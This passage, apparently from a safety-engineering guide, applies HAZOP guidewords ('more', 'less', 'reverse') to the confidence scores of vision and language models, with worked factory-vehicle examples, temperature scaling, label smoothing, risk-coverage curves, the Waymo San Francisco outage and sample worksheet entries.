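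Unfamiliar inputs cause overconfidence in a different way, because softmax has no option for "none of these". Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them images from a dataset with no digits. Most of the methods they tested still gave high confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues found a possible reason. When they corrupted the images, the outputs of encoders trained on satellite and aerial images changed less than those of general-purpose encoders, but lost just as much information about the correct class. A classifier that receives almost the same numbers as before will report almost the same confidence.

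Many language models have a further source of error in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which follows their initial training and adjusts them towards answers that people rate highly. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, cite earlier work showing that this distorts the model's internal probabilities. A percentage that the model writes beside its answer is not a simple replacement for those probabilities, because the model generates it as text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn from text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often the models' own answers are right.

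*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It also cites a 2023 finding that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. A team therefore has to test whichever number its system uses.

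### Image models under distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested a network under distribution shift, which Guo and colleagues had not done. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on 80 distorted versions of the test set, made with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The median ECE was 0.102, and on a quarter of the versions it was above 0.164. Averaging the outputs of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks cut the median to 0.032.

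*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. As distortion increased, their accuracy and ECE both fell. Distribution shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, which brought scores that had been too low closer to the models' actual accuracy. However, when the researchers retrained the models on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with classification error in all of them, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

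The encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested started out well calibrated rather than underconfident, so shift made them overconfident. On two datasets where every encoder received ordinary colour images, the average ECE on clean images was 0.023 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures and 0.024 for general ones. Under moderately heavy simulated cloud, the averages rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. The clean-image figures did not predict the increase or which group would do worse.

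Both studies relied largely on simulated damage. Roschewitz and colleagues instead used real changes, such as a new hospital scanner, a different way of staining tissue samples or photographs from another region. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. That is a good reason to start from a pretrained model, but the satellite results show that the system still needs testing under the conditions it will meet. For the vehicle, those might be a dirty lens, low winter sun through a doorway or a new kind of packaging.

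### What language models say about their own confidence

Stated confidence is easy to test because anyone who can question a model can also ask how sure it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), and published their analysis plan in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

Overconfidence depends strongly on difficulty, which the average does not show. In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and stated their confidence that the guess was within a certain number of years. For the hardest version, within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. On easy tests they were underconfident. Michael and colleagues note that people show the same pattern, and that the simplest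 explanation is that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. For a HAZOP, this suggests looking for overconfidence first on the hardest tasks.

Results also differ widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored the stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 because of severe overconfidence, although it was one of the company's newest models in the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and was, if anything, underconfident.

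*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compared models on reading values from charts and tables and on answering financial questions that required combining facts from several documents. On the charts and tables, the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 97.9 out of 100, and its answers were right 97.1% of the time. On the document questions, its answers were right 82.9% of the time, even when it received only the relevant files. According to Sánchez, models' stated confidence on the document questions is the same whether their answers are right or wrong. Sánchez, who works for a company developing such audits, warns that several of the paper's conclusions depend on how the grading software judged an answer.

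The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling and to give a probability for each. It settled nine of the 87 conjectures suitable for the analysis, but its probabilities implied that it would settle about 54.

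| Source | Task | Mean stated confidence | Share right or solved | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | All question sets, 11 models | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| Michael and colleagues | Age at death within one year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| Sánchez | Charts, GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Sánchez | Charts, Anthropic's Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Open conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |

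The way Khaitan and colleagues obtained their list probably widened the gap, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick those it has overrated. A gate has much the same effect because it accepts the answers with the highest scores. If the scores contain random error, a disproportionate number of the accepted answers will have scores that are too high. This is another reason to measure accepted answers separately.

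The results for GPT-5.6-sol also show how the score could mislead a person. A financial analyst who checked the model's work on charts would find that a stated confidence of 98 could be trusted. If the analyst then stopped checking and moved on to the documents, about one answer in six would be wrong. Sánchez stresses that the person who signs the report bears the consequences, but did not measure how readers react to stated confidence. The claim that people would check less is an inference, though it is consistent with automation bias.

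### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most effective correction that developers can apply after training. In the notation used earlier for softmax, the corrected confidence is

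$$q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the model gives the same answers as before. Engineers choose the temperature as follows:

1. They collect answers with known outcomes from data that the model did not train on.
2. They try a value of T and recompute the confidence of every answer.
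3. They compute the average negative log-likelihood.
4. They repeat this to find the T with the lowest loss, then use that value for all later inputs.

With two classes, such as "clear" and "blocked", the confidence depends only on the difference d between the two logits:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A score of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of ln 99, or 4.595. Suppose that the engineers have 1,000 answers with this score and only 900 are right. Three values of T give these results:

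| T | Corrected score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.990 | 0.470 |
| 2.09 | 0.900 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.349 |

The loss is lowest at T = 2.09, where the score matches the share of right answers. The method can work well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues found that it cut the ECE of the 110-layer network described above from 12.7% to 1.0%.

A lower ECE does not guarantee a safer gate. In the factory example, the model now reports 0.99 both for the 8,000 verdicts where that score is accurate and for the 1,500 where it is too high. If both logits are available and the engineers fit a temperature to all 10,000 verdicts, they get about 1.24. Scores of 0.99 become 0.976, scores of 0.60 become 0.58, and the ECE falls from 0.0135 to about 0.001. But no single temperature can separate the two groups that scored 0.99, because their logits are identical. Their new score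 of 0.976 is still above the threshold of 0.95, so the gate accepts the same 9,500 verdicts, including the same 230 errors.

Distribution shift causes a different failure. The temperature is right for the mixture of inputs used to fit it, and nothing in the method adjusts it when that mixture changes. Here are two invented models, each with a temperature that makes its score correct on familiar data:

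| | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Share right on familiar data | 90% | 90% |
| Fitted temperature | 2.09 | 0.63 |
| Corrected score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share right after the shift | 70% | 75% |
| Overstatement after the shift, raw score | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Overstatement after the shift, corrected score | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The correction still helps the overconfident model, but not enough. It triples the underconfident model's error, because the engineers raised that model's scores to fit familiar data and the raised scores were too high once the data shifted.

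Published measurements include both outcomes. On the distorted ImageNet photographs, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.072, which was still more than twice the ensemble's. On online ad-click data that they altered to imitate changes over time, it raised the median from 0.097 to 0.113. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. The second invented model shows how such an increase can happen to a model that starts out underconfident.

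More elaborate corrections have had mixed results. Lehmann and colleagues found that neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could compensate for shift. Their ensembles all used encoders with fixed weights, which may explain why they helped less than those of Ovadia and colleagues, whose networks were trained separately from the start. Another method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

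Roschewitz and colleagues had more success with a small change to the first step. They added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, equal to about 10% of its size. For single models, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks but often made it somewhat worse on familiar data. For ensembles, it often made calibration worse, and they recommend fitting an ordinary temperature to each member before averaging. A team reviewing a system that uses temperature scaling should ask which data the engineers used to fit the temperature and how the corrected score performed on different data.

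### Safeguards and the worksheet entry

An inflated score disables any safeguard that depends on it, so the team needs safeguards that work without the score. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a system that acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world. In one of its examples, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but an obstructed view leaves it only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance. A check that compares the two distances would stop the robot however high the planner's confidence was. The check needs its own reliable measurement, because a controller that uses the same outdated map as the planner will allow the same mistake.

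The factory also needs a way to detect when the score becomes inflated. The operator in the example has time to check 1,000 more verdicts on an ordinary day, and could draw them at random from those the gate accepted. This sample should contain about 10 errors if the scores are accurate, and about 24 with the inflated scores. Assuming errors are independent, an alarm set at 18 errors would go off by chance on about one ordinary day in 70, and would catch the inflated score on about nine days in ten. A sample from the whole site could still miss a problem confined to the loading bay, so areas with unusual conditions need their own samples.

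A worksheet entry for the vehicle might then read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Score sent from the vision model to the gate |
| Parameter | Confidence score |
| Guideword | More |
| Deviation | Overconfidence: a daily sample of 1,000 accepted verdicts contains 18 or more errors, against 10 expected |
| Causes | Overfitting to all-or-nothing labels; lighting or objects missing from the calibration data; a temperature that no longer suits the inputs |
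| Consequences | The vehicle drives on more wrong verdicts (230 a day instead of 80 in the worked case); the camera outvotes the laser scanner if the system fuses them; referrals fall, so the fault looks like an improvement |
| Safeguards | The laser scanner, provided that it can stop the vehicle by itself |
| Actions | Start the daily sample, with separate samples for the loading bay (operations manager); test the score with dirty lenses, low sun and new packaging (perception engineer) |

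## Less: the score is too low

The guideword "less" points to underconfidence, in which a group of answers is right more often than its scores indicate. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may even help in medicine and other safety-critical fields, where cautious predictions are often preferable to overconfident ones. In the factory, that holds only while the operator can keep up with the extra work. A team may miss this limit and leave the worksheet row almost empty, because a cautious score seems only to add a little time.

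### The factory vehicle with an understated score

Suppose the vision model reports 0.90 for 4,000 of the 8,000 verdicts that used to score 0.99. It still makes the same mistakes, so 40 of these 4,000 verdicts are wrong.

| | Ordinary day | 4,000 verdicts reported as 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts accepted | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 80 | 40 |
| Referrals | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share wrong among referrals | 17.5% | 6.5% |
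| Diagnostic coverage of the gate | 81% | 91% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.036 |
| CCE | 0 | 0 |

The gate has improved by the usual safety measures. It accepts half as many errors, and a CCE of zero makes the score conservative as Ruchkin and colleagues define it. But the operator can answer only 3,000 of the 6,000 referrals, so the outcome depends on what the vehicle does when a referral goes unanswered.

If the vehicle stays where it is when a request goes unanswered, it is available less of the time. It makes 3,000 such stops a day, and if the operator answers a random half of the requests, about 2,805 of those stops are in front of a clear path. If unanswered requests instead time out to "proceed", 195 of the 390 referred errors pass unchecked. Adding the 40 errors that the gate accepts gives 235, nearly three times the ordinary 80 and slightly more than the 230 caused by the overconfident score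 in the previous section.

The change from safe to unsafe is abrupt. The table assumes that unanswered requests default to "proceed" when they time out, and that they are a random selection of the requests.

| Verdicts moved from 0.99 to 0.90 | Referrals | Unanswered | Errors the gate accepts | Errors that time out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
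| 1,500 | 3,500 | 500 | 65 | 52 | 117 |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 40 | 195 | 235 |

The low score reduces accidents up to 1,000 moved verdicts, but the benefit is gone by about 1,100. An engineer who found fewer accidents with a slightly underconfident score therefore could not assume that a more underconfident one would be even safer.

The order in which the operator works also matters. If the operator took the lowest scores first, the 3,000 answers would cover all 500 verdicts at 0.60 and 2,500 of those at 0.90. About 104 errors would then time out instead of 195, for a total of 144. This change would take little effort, but the result would still be worse than on an ordinary day.

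### Referral overload in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm the choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some replies came late enough to add to the congestion.

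Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, and Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages there. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

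Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo has not said that a low confidence score triggered the requests, so this is not a measured case of underconfidence. It is still good evidence about what happens after cars send requests, because a queue grows the same way whatever triggered them.

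A daily capacity is too coarse. If the factory operator's 3,000 daily answers are spread over 24 hours, the operator can answer 125 an hour. A lighting fault that caused 500 referrals in one hour would take four hours to clear, even if the day's total stayed below 3,000. The team should write the capacity into the worksheet as answers per hour, or per minute if the vehicle cannot wait long. It should also ask which single event could make many scores fall together.

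Waymo's remedy was to reduce the number of questions. Wang reports that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact an assistant. This shortens the queue by removing a check, so a HAZOP team should examine such a change as a new gate with its own accepted errors.

### What frequent false alarms do to the operator

The worked example assumes that the operator catches every error among the referrals answered. That assumption gets weaker as the score falls, because a smaller share of referrals concern a blocked path. The share is about one in six on an ordinary day and about one in 15 when the score is understated.

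Rarity alone makes people miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did. The pictures were artificial and the volunteers were not professional screeners, so the percentages will not carry over to a factory, but the concern is that people there will also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

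People also answer fewer alarms when most of them are false. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which participants worked on another task while responding to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. An operator who did the same with mostly false referrals would ignore most of them, including most of those for real obstacles.

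Evidence from working air traffic controllers is more reassuring. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 automatic alerts about possible collisions and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or reacting more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

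Controllers can do that because they watch the traffic themselves. The factory operator sees a picture only when the vehicle sends one, and has no earlier view of the aisle to compare it with. The laboratory results are therefore probably the better guide here. If the operator missed one in ten of the blocked paths among the 3,000 answered referrals, about 20 errors would pass in addition to the 235.

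### Unnecessary stopping and braking

A vehicle usually stops by default when its confidence score is low, and teams often record stopping as the safe state. As a counterexample, Molloy and McDermid note that an ordinary car's automatic emergency brake could cause a tail-end collision by reacting to an obstacle that isn't there. They argue this by reasoning and do not measure how often it happens. In San Francisco, the harm came from where the cars stopped. A factory vehicle that stops to wait for an answer could block a fire door or force a forklift into the pedestrian lane, hazards that the gate's designers may never have considered.

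The worksheet should therefore say where the vehicle stops, what may be following it and how long it can stay there, because "vehicle stops" alone does not describe a consequence.

### When a low score deletes a pedestrian

Many object detectors use a threshold in the opposite way from the factory gate. They propose many boxes, give each a score for containing an object, and discard every box below the threshold without referring it to anyone, so the rest of the system has no record of it.

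Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.50 and gives 100 boxes a score of 0.70, and 70 of those boxes contain a person. The scores are accurate, and the detector reports all 100 boxes. If it scores the same boxes at 0.45, it discards them all, including the 70 that contain a person. The vehicle then finds nothing in the way, and the vision model may issue a "path clear" verdict at 0.99. Underconfidence in the detector can therefore cause overconfidence at the gate, and a team that examines only the final score would look for the cause in the wrong place.

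People who are partly hidden are especially at risk from low scores. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024), a study of a common family of detectors, found that when objects overlap or look alike, the models produce several boxes with middling scores instead of one with a high score. A threshold set too high can remove all of these boxes.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes setting the threshold no higher than the value at which the detector misses the fewest foreground pedestrians, who matter most for safety. A lower threshold cannot cause new misses in that group, though it can add "ghost" detections of people who are not there. Engineers have to find this limit on test data, and a change in the weather can lower the scores of real pedestrians below it.

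*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one set of road images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects at its chosen threshold. The engineers had tuned the thresholds once, on familiar data, which does not guarantee any particular miss rate on other data. The missed objects may have scored too low, or the detector may never have found them, and a team would need the discarded boxes to tell which.

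The hazardous direction therefore depends on what a low score triggers:

| What a low score triggers | If the score is too low | If the score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| A referral that someone answers in time | Delay | The vehicle acts on more errors |
| A referral that times out to "stop" | Lost availability; hazards of standing still | The vehicle acts on more errors |
| A referral that times out to "proceed" | Errors pass once the operator is overloaded | The vehicle acts on more errors |
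| Removal of a detected object | The vehicle may hit a real person or object | Braking for objects that are not there |

### Why scores run low

Label smoothing, which the previous section described as a remedy for overconfidence, can go too far. With K classes and a smoothing share α, a model that fits its smoothed labels perfectly gives an answer with a true probability p of being right the score

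$$q = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With two classes, "clear" and "blocked", and 10% smoothing, a score that should be 0.99 becomes 0.941. Every verdict that used to score 0.99 now falls below the gate's threshold of 0.95, so all 10,000 verdicts a day go to the operator. With 5% smoothing, the same verdicts would score 0.966 and pass.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) treated the lower scores as a benefit, presenting smoothing as a way to calibrate a network without temperature scaling. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues objected in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that smoothing merely makes a model artificially underconfident. They trained the same network with different amounts of smoothing and tested it on increasingly distorted photographs. The best amount depended on the level of distortion, but after temperature scaling, the network trained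 without smoothing was the best calibrated at every level. They argued that an underconfident model is biased towards difficult conditions and fits normal ones worse.

If smoothing lowered every score as the formula predicts, engineers could lower the threshold to match. The factory's three scores would become 0.941, 0.86 and 0.59, and a threshold of 0.90 would accept the same 8,000 verdicts as before. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) confirmed this for a language model's stated confidence, where temperature scaling did not change the trade-off between accepting more answers and accepting more errors.

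Real networks do not fit all their data equally well, however. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing lowers the winning logit more when the answer is likely to be right. In the notation above, the average extra push at each training step is proportional to

$$\alpha\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With two classes and 10% label smoothing, the score drops by 0.049 for an answer with a 99% chance of being right and by 0.010 for one with a 60% chance. When Xia and colleagues allowed only 1% of accepted answers on ImageNet to be wrong, their smoothed models could accept almost no answers. In a street scene, another smoothed model was extremely confident about some pavement that it had labelled as road. The same model can therefore be underconfident about its right answers and overconfident about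 a wrong one.

Recalibration can also make the score too low, because the temperature that corrects one version of a model may be wrong for the next. In the previous section's example, a temperature of 2.09 corrected an overconfident model. If its replacement already gives 0.80 to answers that are right 90% of the time, applying the old temperature without refitting it lowers that score to 0.66.

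A careful engineer could also cause this fault by calibrating on difficult data. Suppose 4,000 of the factory's verdicts come from a bright hall where the model always reports 0.99 and is right 99% of the time. The engineers fit a separate temperature for this hall, but use pictures taken through a dirty lens, on which only 90% of the verdicts are right. They again get a temperature of 2.09. With a clean lens, the hall's verdicts now score 0.90 although 99% of them are still right, which is the same deviation as in the worked example.

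Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, tested the idea by adding random noise to the calibration images in ten steps, until the model was only guessing. For one network that sorts small photographs, a temperature fitted to the noisy images cut the average ECE under other kinds of distortion from 0.158 to 0.053. On undistorted ImageNet photographs, the same method left errors similar to those of an uncorrected model. The paper reports the size of these errors but not their direction. Underconfidence is the likely explanation, because too high a temperature lowers scores. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that fits a rising step function instead of a single number, did not have this drawback.

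Some scores are low because nobody has set their scale. Image-text models such as CLIP compare a picture with several captions and give each a similarity. If three captions have similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, softmax turns them into nearly equal shares, and the best caption gets 0.35. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 before applying softmax raises that share to 0.993. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets the temperature by matching the image-text model's scores to those of a second model, without needing correct labels. But the second model tends to become overconfident under distribution shift, so matching its scores may make the image-text model overconfident too.

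### Measured cases

Hekler and colleagues provide the clearest recent measurements on images. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models they tested, classified 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, with an ECE of 0.094. If its scores were too low throughout the range, its average confidence was about 77%. An older model, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so the fault is easy to repair on familiar data. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on severely distorted images. Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer models' confidence scores are too low, but list architecture, training data and regularisation as possible causes.

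Language models are underconfident on easy questions. In the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, models that had to guess within 20 years stated an average confidence of 80.5%, while their true chance of being right was 92.0%. The models were also consistently underconfident on school-level science questions and on reading comprehension, apart from one small model. Fable 5, a newer model, was also underconfident in the chart test by Sánchez.

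The same study by Michael and colleagues found that, in the age-at-death test, models without extended reasoning stated a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, and some did so every time. This matters for setting thresholds because a model that works in steps of 5% gives no score between 0.95 and 1. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 would accept every answer the model rounds to 95%, and raising the threshold to 0.96 would make the gate refer them all.

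### Detection and the worksheet entry

Underconfidence is easier to detect than overconfidence because the operator already reviews the affected verdicts. On an ordinary day, 10% of the verdicts scored 0.90 are wrong. When the score is too low, this group contains 5,500 verdicts and 190 errors, an error rate of 3.5%. An alarm that goes off when the error rate falls below 7% would detect the problem within a day. It would almost never go off by chance on an ordinary day, when the group contains 1,500 independent verdicts.

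An operator who has started to approve referrals by reflex will record fewer errors, just as if the score had become too low. Adding pictures of known blocked paths to the operator's queue distinguishes the two explanations, because an attentive operator will still catch the blocked paths.

Lowering the threshold to 0.90 is a poor fix, because the gate would also accept the 1,500 verdicts whose 0.90 score is accurate, including 150 errors. The engineers have to correct the affected group's scores instead.

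| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Score sent from the vision model to the gate |
| Parameter | Confidence score |
| Guideword | Less |
| Deviation | Underconfidence: fewer than 7% of a day's reviewed verdicts at 0.90 are wrong, against 10% expected |
| Causes | Too much label smoothing; a temperature kept from an earlier model or fitted to harder images than the vehicle meets |
| Consequences | Referrals exceed the operator's capacity (6,000 a day against 3,000 in the worked case); the vehicle blocks aisles, or 235 errors pass if requests time out to "proceed"; the operator becomes less attentive |
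| Safeguards | The operator, up to 125 answers an hour; the laser scanner, provided that it can stop the vehicle by itself |
| Actions | Make unanswered requests time out to a stop in a marked refuge (control engineer); show the lowest scores first and add test pictures to the queue (operations manager); refit the temperature on ordinary images from each area (perception engineer); list the boxes that the detector discards near the path (perception engineer) |

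## Reverse: wrong answers score higher than right ones

The guideword "reverse" applies when a higher score means a lower chance that the answer is right, so the gate accepts answers it should refer and vice versa. A score that is too high or too low may still put the answers in a useful order. When the order is wrong, the usual corrections do not fix it, and the figures a site watches from day to day may not change.

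A team should establish how far the fault extends, because the symptoms differ:

| Pattern | AUROC | Effect of a higher threshold on the error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full inversion | Below 0.5 for the whole set | Tends to raise it |
| Inversion within a subgroup | Below 0.5 in the subgroup, often above 0.5 overall | Tends to raise it in the subgroup, and may lower it overall |
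| Loss of order | About 0.5 | Leaves it about the same |

A coding fault that swaps confidence and uncertainty also produces full inversion. In that case the model has learned nothing wrong, and a programmer can fix the fault in one line.

### The factory vehicle with swapped scores

Suppose that 1,000 of the vehicle's daily verdicts come from a packing hall. Half of them concern a bay full of pallets in reflective film. The model gets 200 of these 500 wrong and, on an ordinary day, scores all 500 at 0.60. The other half concern an aisle with worn floor markings, where the model gets only 5 wrong and scores all 500 at 0.99.

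The engineers then install a retrained model. It makes exactly the same mistakes as the old one, but it treats a bright, even surface as a sign of clear floor. The film reflects the floor, so the bay's verdicts now score 0.99, while the busy markings in the aisle lower the scores there to 0.60.

| | Ordinary day | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts at 0.99 / 0.90 / 0.60 | 8,000 / 1,500 / 500 | 8,000 / 1,500 / 500 |
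| Overall accuracy | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Referrals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 80 | 275 |
| Diagnostic coverage | 81% | 36% |
| AUROC, all verdicts | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, packing hall | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The gate now accepts the bay's 200 errors and refers the aisle's 5, so accepted errors rise from 80 to 275. This increase doesn't show up in the histogram of scores or the operator's workload.

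The score is inverted in the packing hall, where its AUROC is 0.20, but the AUROC is 0.76 among the other 9,000 verdicts. Together they give an overall AUROC of 0.58, which makes the score look weak rather than inverted. A smaller swap would be even harder to see. If only 100 verdicts from each place had swapped scores, in the same proportions, the overall AUROC would be 0.79. Many reviewers would pass that score, although accepted errors would have risen to 119.

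### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

Researchers call it selective prediction when a model answers some inputs and declines others. Coverage, in this literature, is the share of answers the gate accepts, which has nothing to do with diagnostic coverage. Selective risk at a threshold τ is the error rate among the accepted answers:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with score} \ge \tau}{\text{all answers with score} \ge \tau}$$

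The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls. With a useful score, the curve starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate once the gate accepts everything. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, points out that a random order gives a flat line at the overall error rate. With a fully inverted score, the curve starts high and falls.

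The factory's curve has three points:

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk, ordinary day | Risk after the swap | Risk after the swap, packing hall only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 20.5% |

The last column shows how a higher threshold can increase the error rate among accepted verdicts. A gate that accepted every verdict in the hall would be wrong about one time in five. If a manager responded to a near miss by raising the hall's threshold from 0.60 to 0.95, two in five of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. A stricter gate only removes answers, so the number of accepted errors cannot rise, but here it falls only from 205 to 200. The operator would check 500 more pictures a day to catch five more errors.

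Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare the real curve with the curve for a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. With 95.7% of verdicts right, a perfect ranking would let the factory accept 8,000 a day without error. Some of the gap between the curves is unavoidable because some errors can't be predicted from the image. Rabanser and Papernot define ranking error as the part of the gap that arises because the gate accepted the wrong set of answers.

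Selective risk divides by the number of accepted answers, so it ignores how often the gate accepts anything, which is a drawback in a safety case. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing by all incoming answers instead. For the factory, this gives 0.8% on an ordinary day and 2.75% after the swap. This measure is probably better for a HAZOP, because the danger on the factory floor depends on how many wrong verdicts the vehicle acts on.

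### How a model learns an inverted order

The usual cause is a cue that goes with the right answer in most of the training data and with the wrong one elsewhere. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example in which photographs of water birds mostly have water in the background, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background and ignoring the bird. It may then label a water bird on land as a land bird with high confidence, because the background is a strong cue for the wrong answer.

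They also built a toy simulation with two features, one that determines the correct label and one that only tends to accompany it. A classifier drew a boundary between the classes, and its confidence in each answer was the input's distance from that boundary. When the two features were correlated in the training data, the boundary tilted, leaving a large region where the classifier was both wrong and confident.

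Their main concern is active learning, in which engineers label the pictures the model is least sure of. The factory does something similar if it retrains on the operator's answers, since these cover only referred verdicts. Such a training set leaves out the confident errors, so retraining may never correct them. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead average the uncertainty over each source of data, such as a camera or a region, and seek labels from the most uncertain sources. This method would select the packing hall, whose average score is 0.795 against 0.975 elsewhere. If the engineers treated the bay as a separate source, the method would miss it, because the bay's average score is 0.99.

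The score can also be inverted within a subgroup because the model is usually wrong about that subgroup. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, analysed this using the margin, which is the confidence, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. They proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the normal curve, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if the model is right at least half the time before any threshold is applied, and steadily reduces it otherwise.

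For example, suppose a group's margins follow a normal curve with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The model is right 31% of the time when it answers everything. If the gate accepts only answers with margins above 1 or below −1, accuracy among the accepted answers drops to 18%. On this scale, those margins correspond to a two-class score of at least 0.88.

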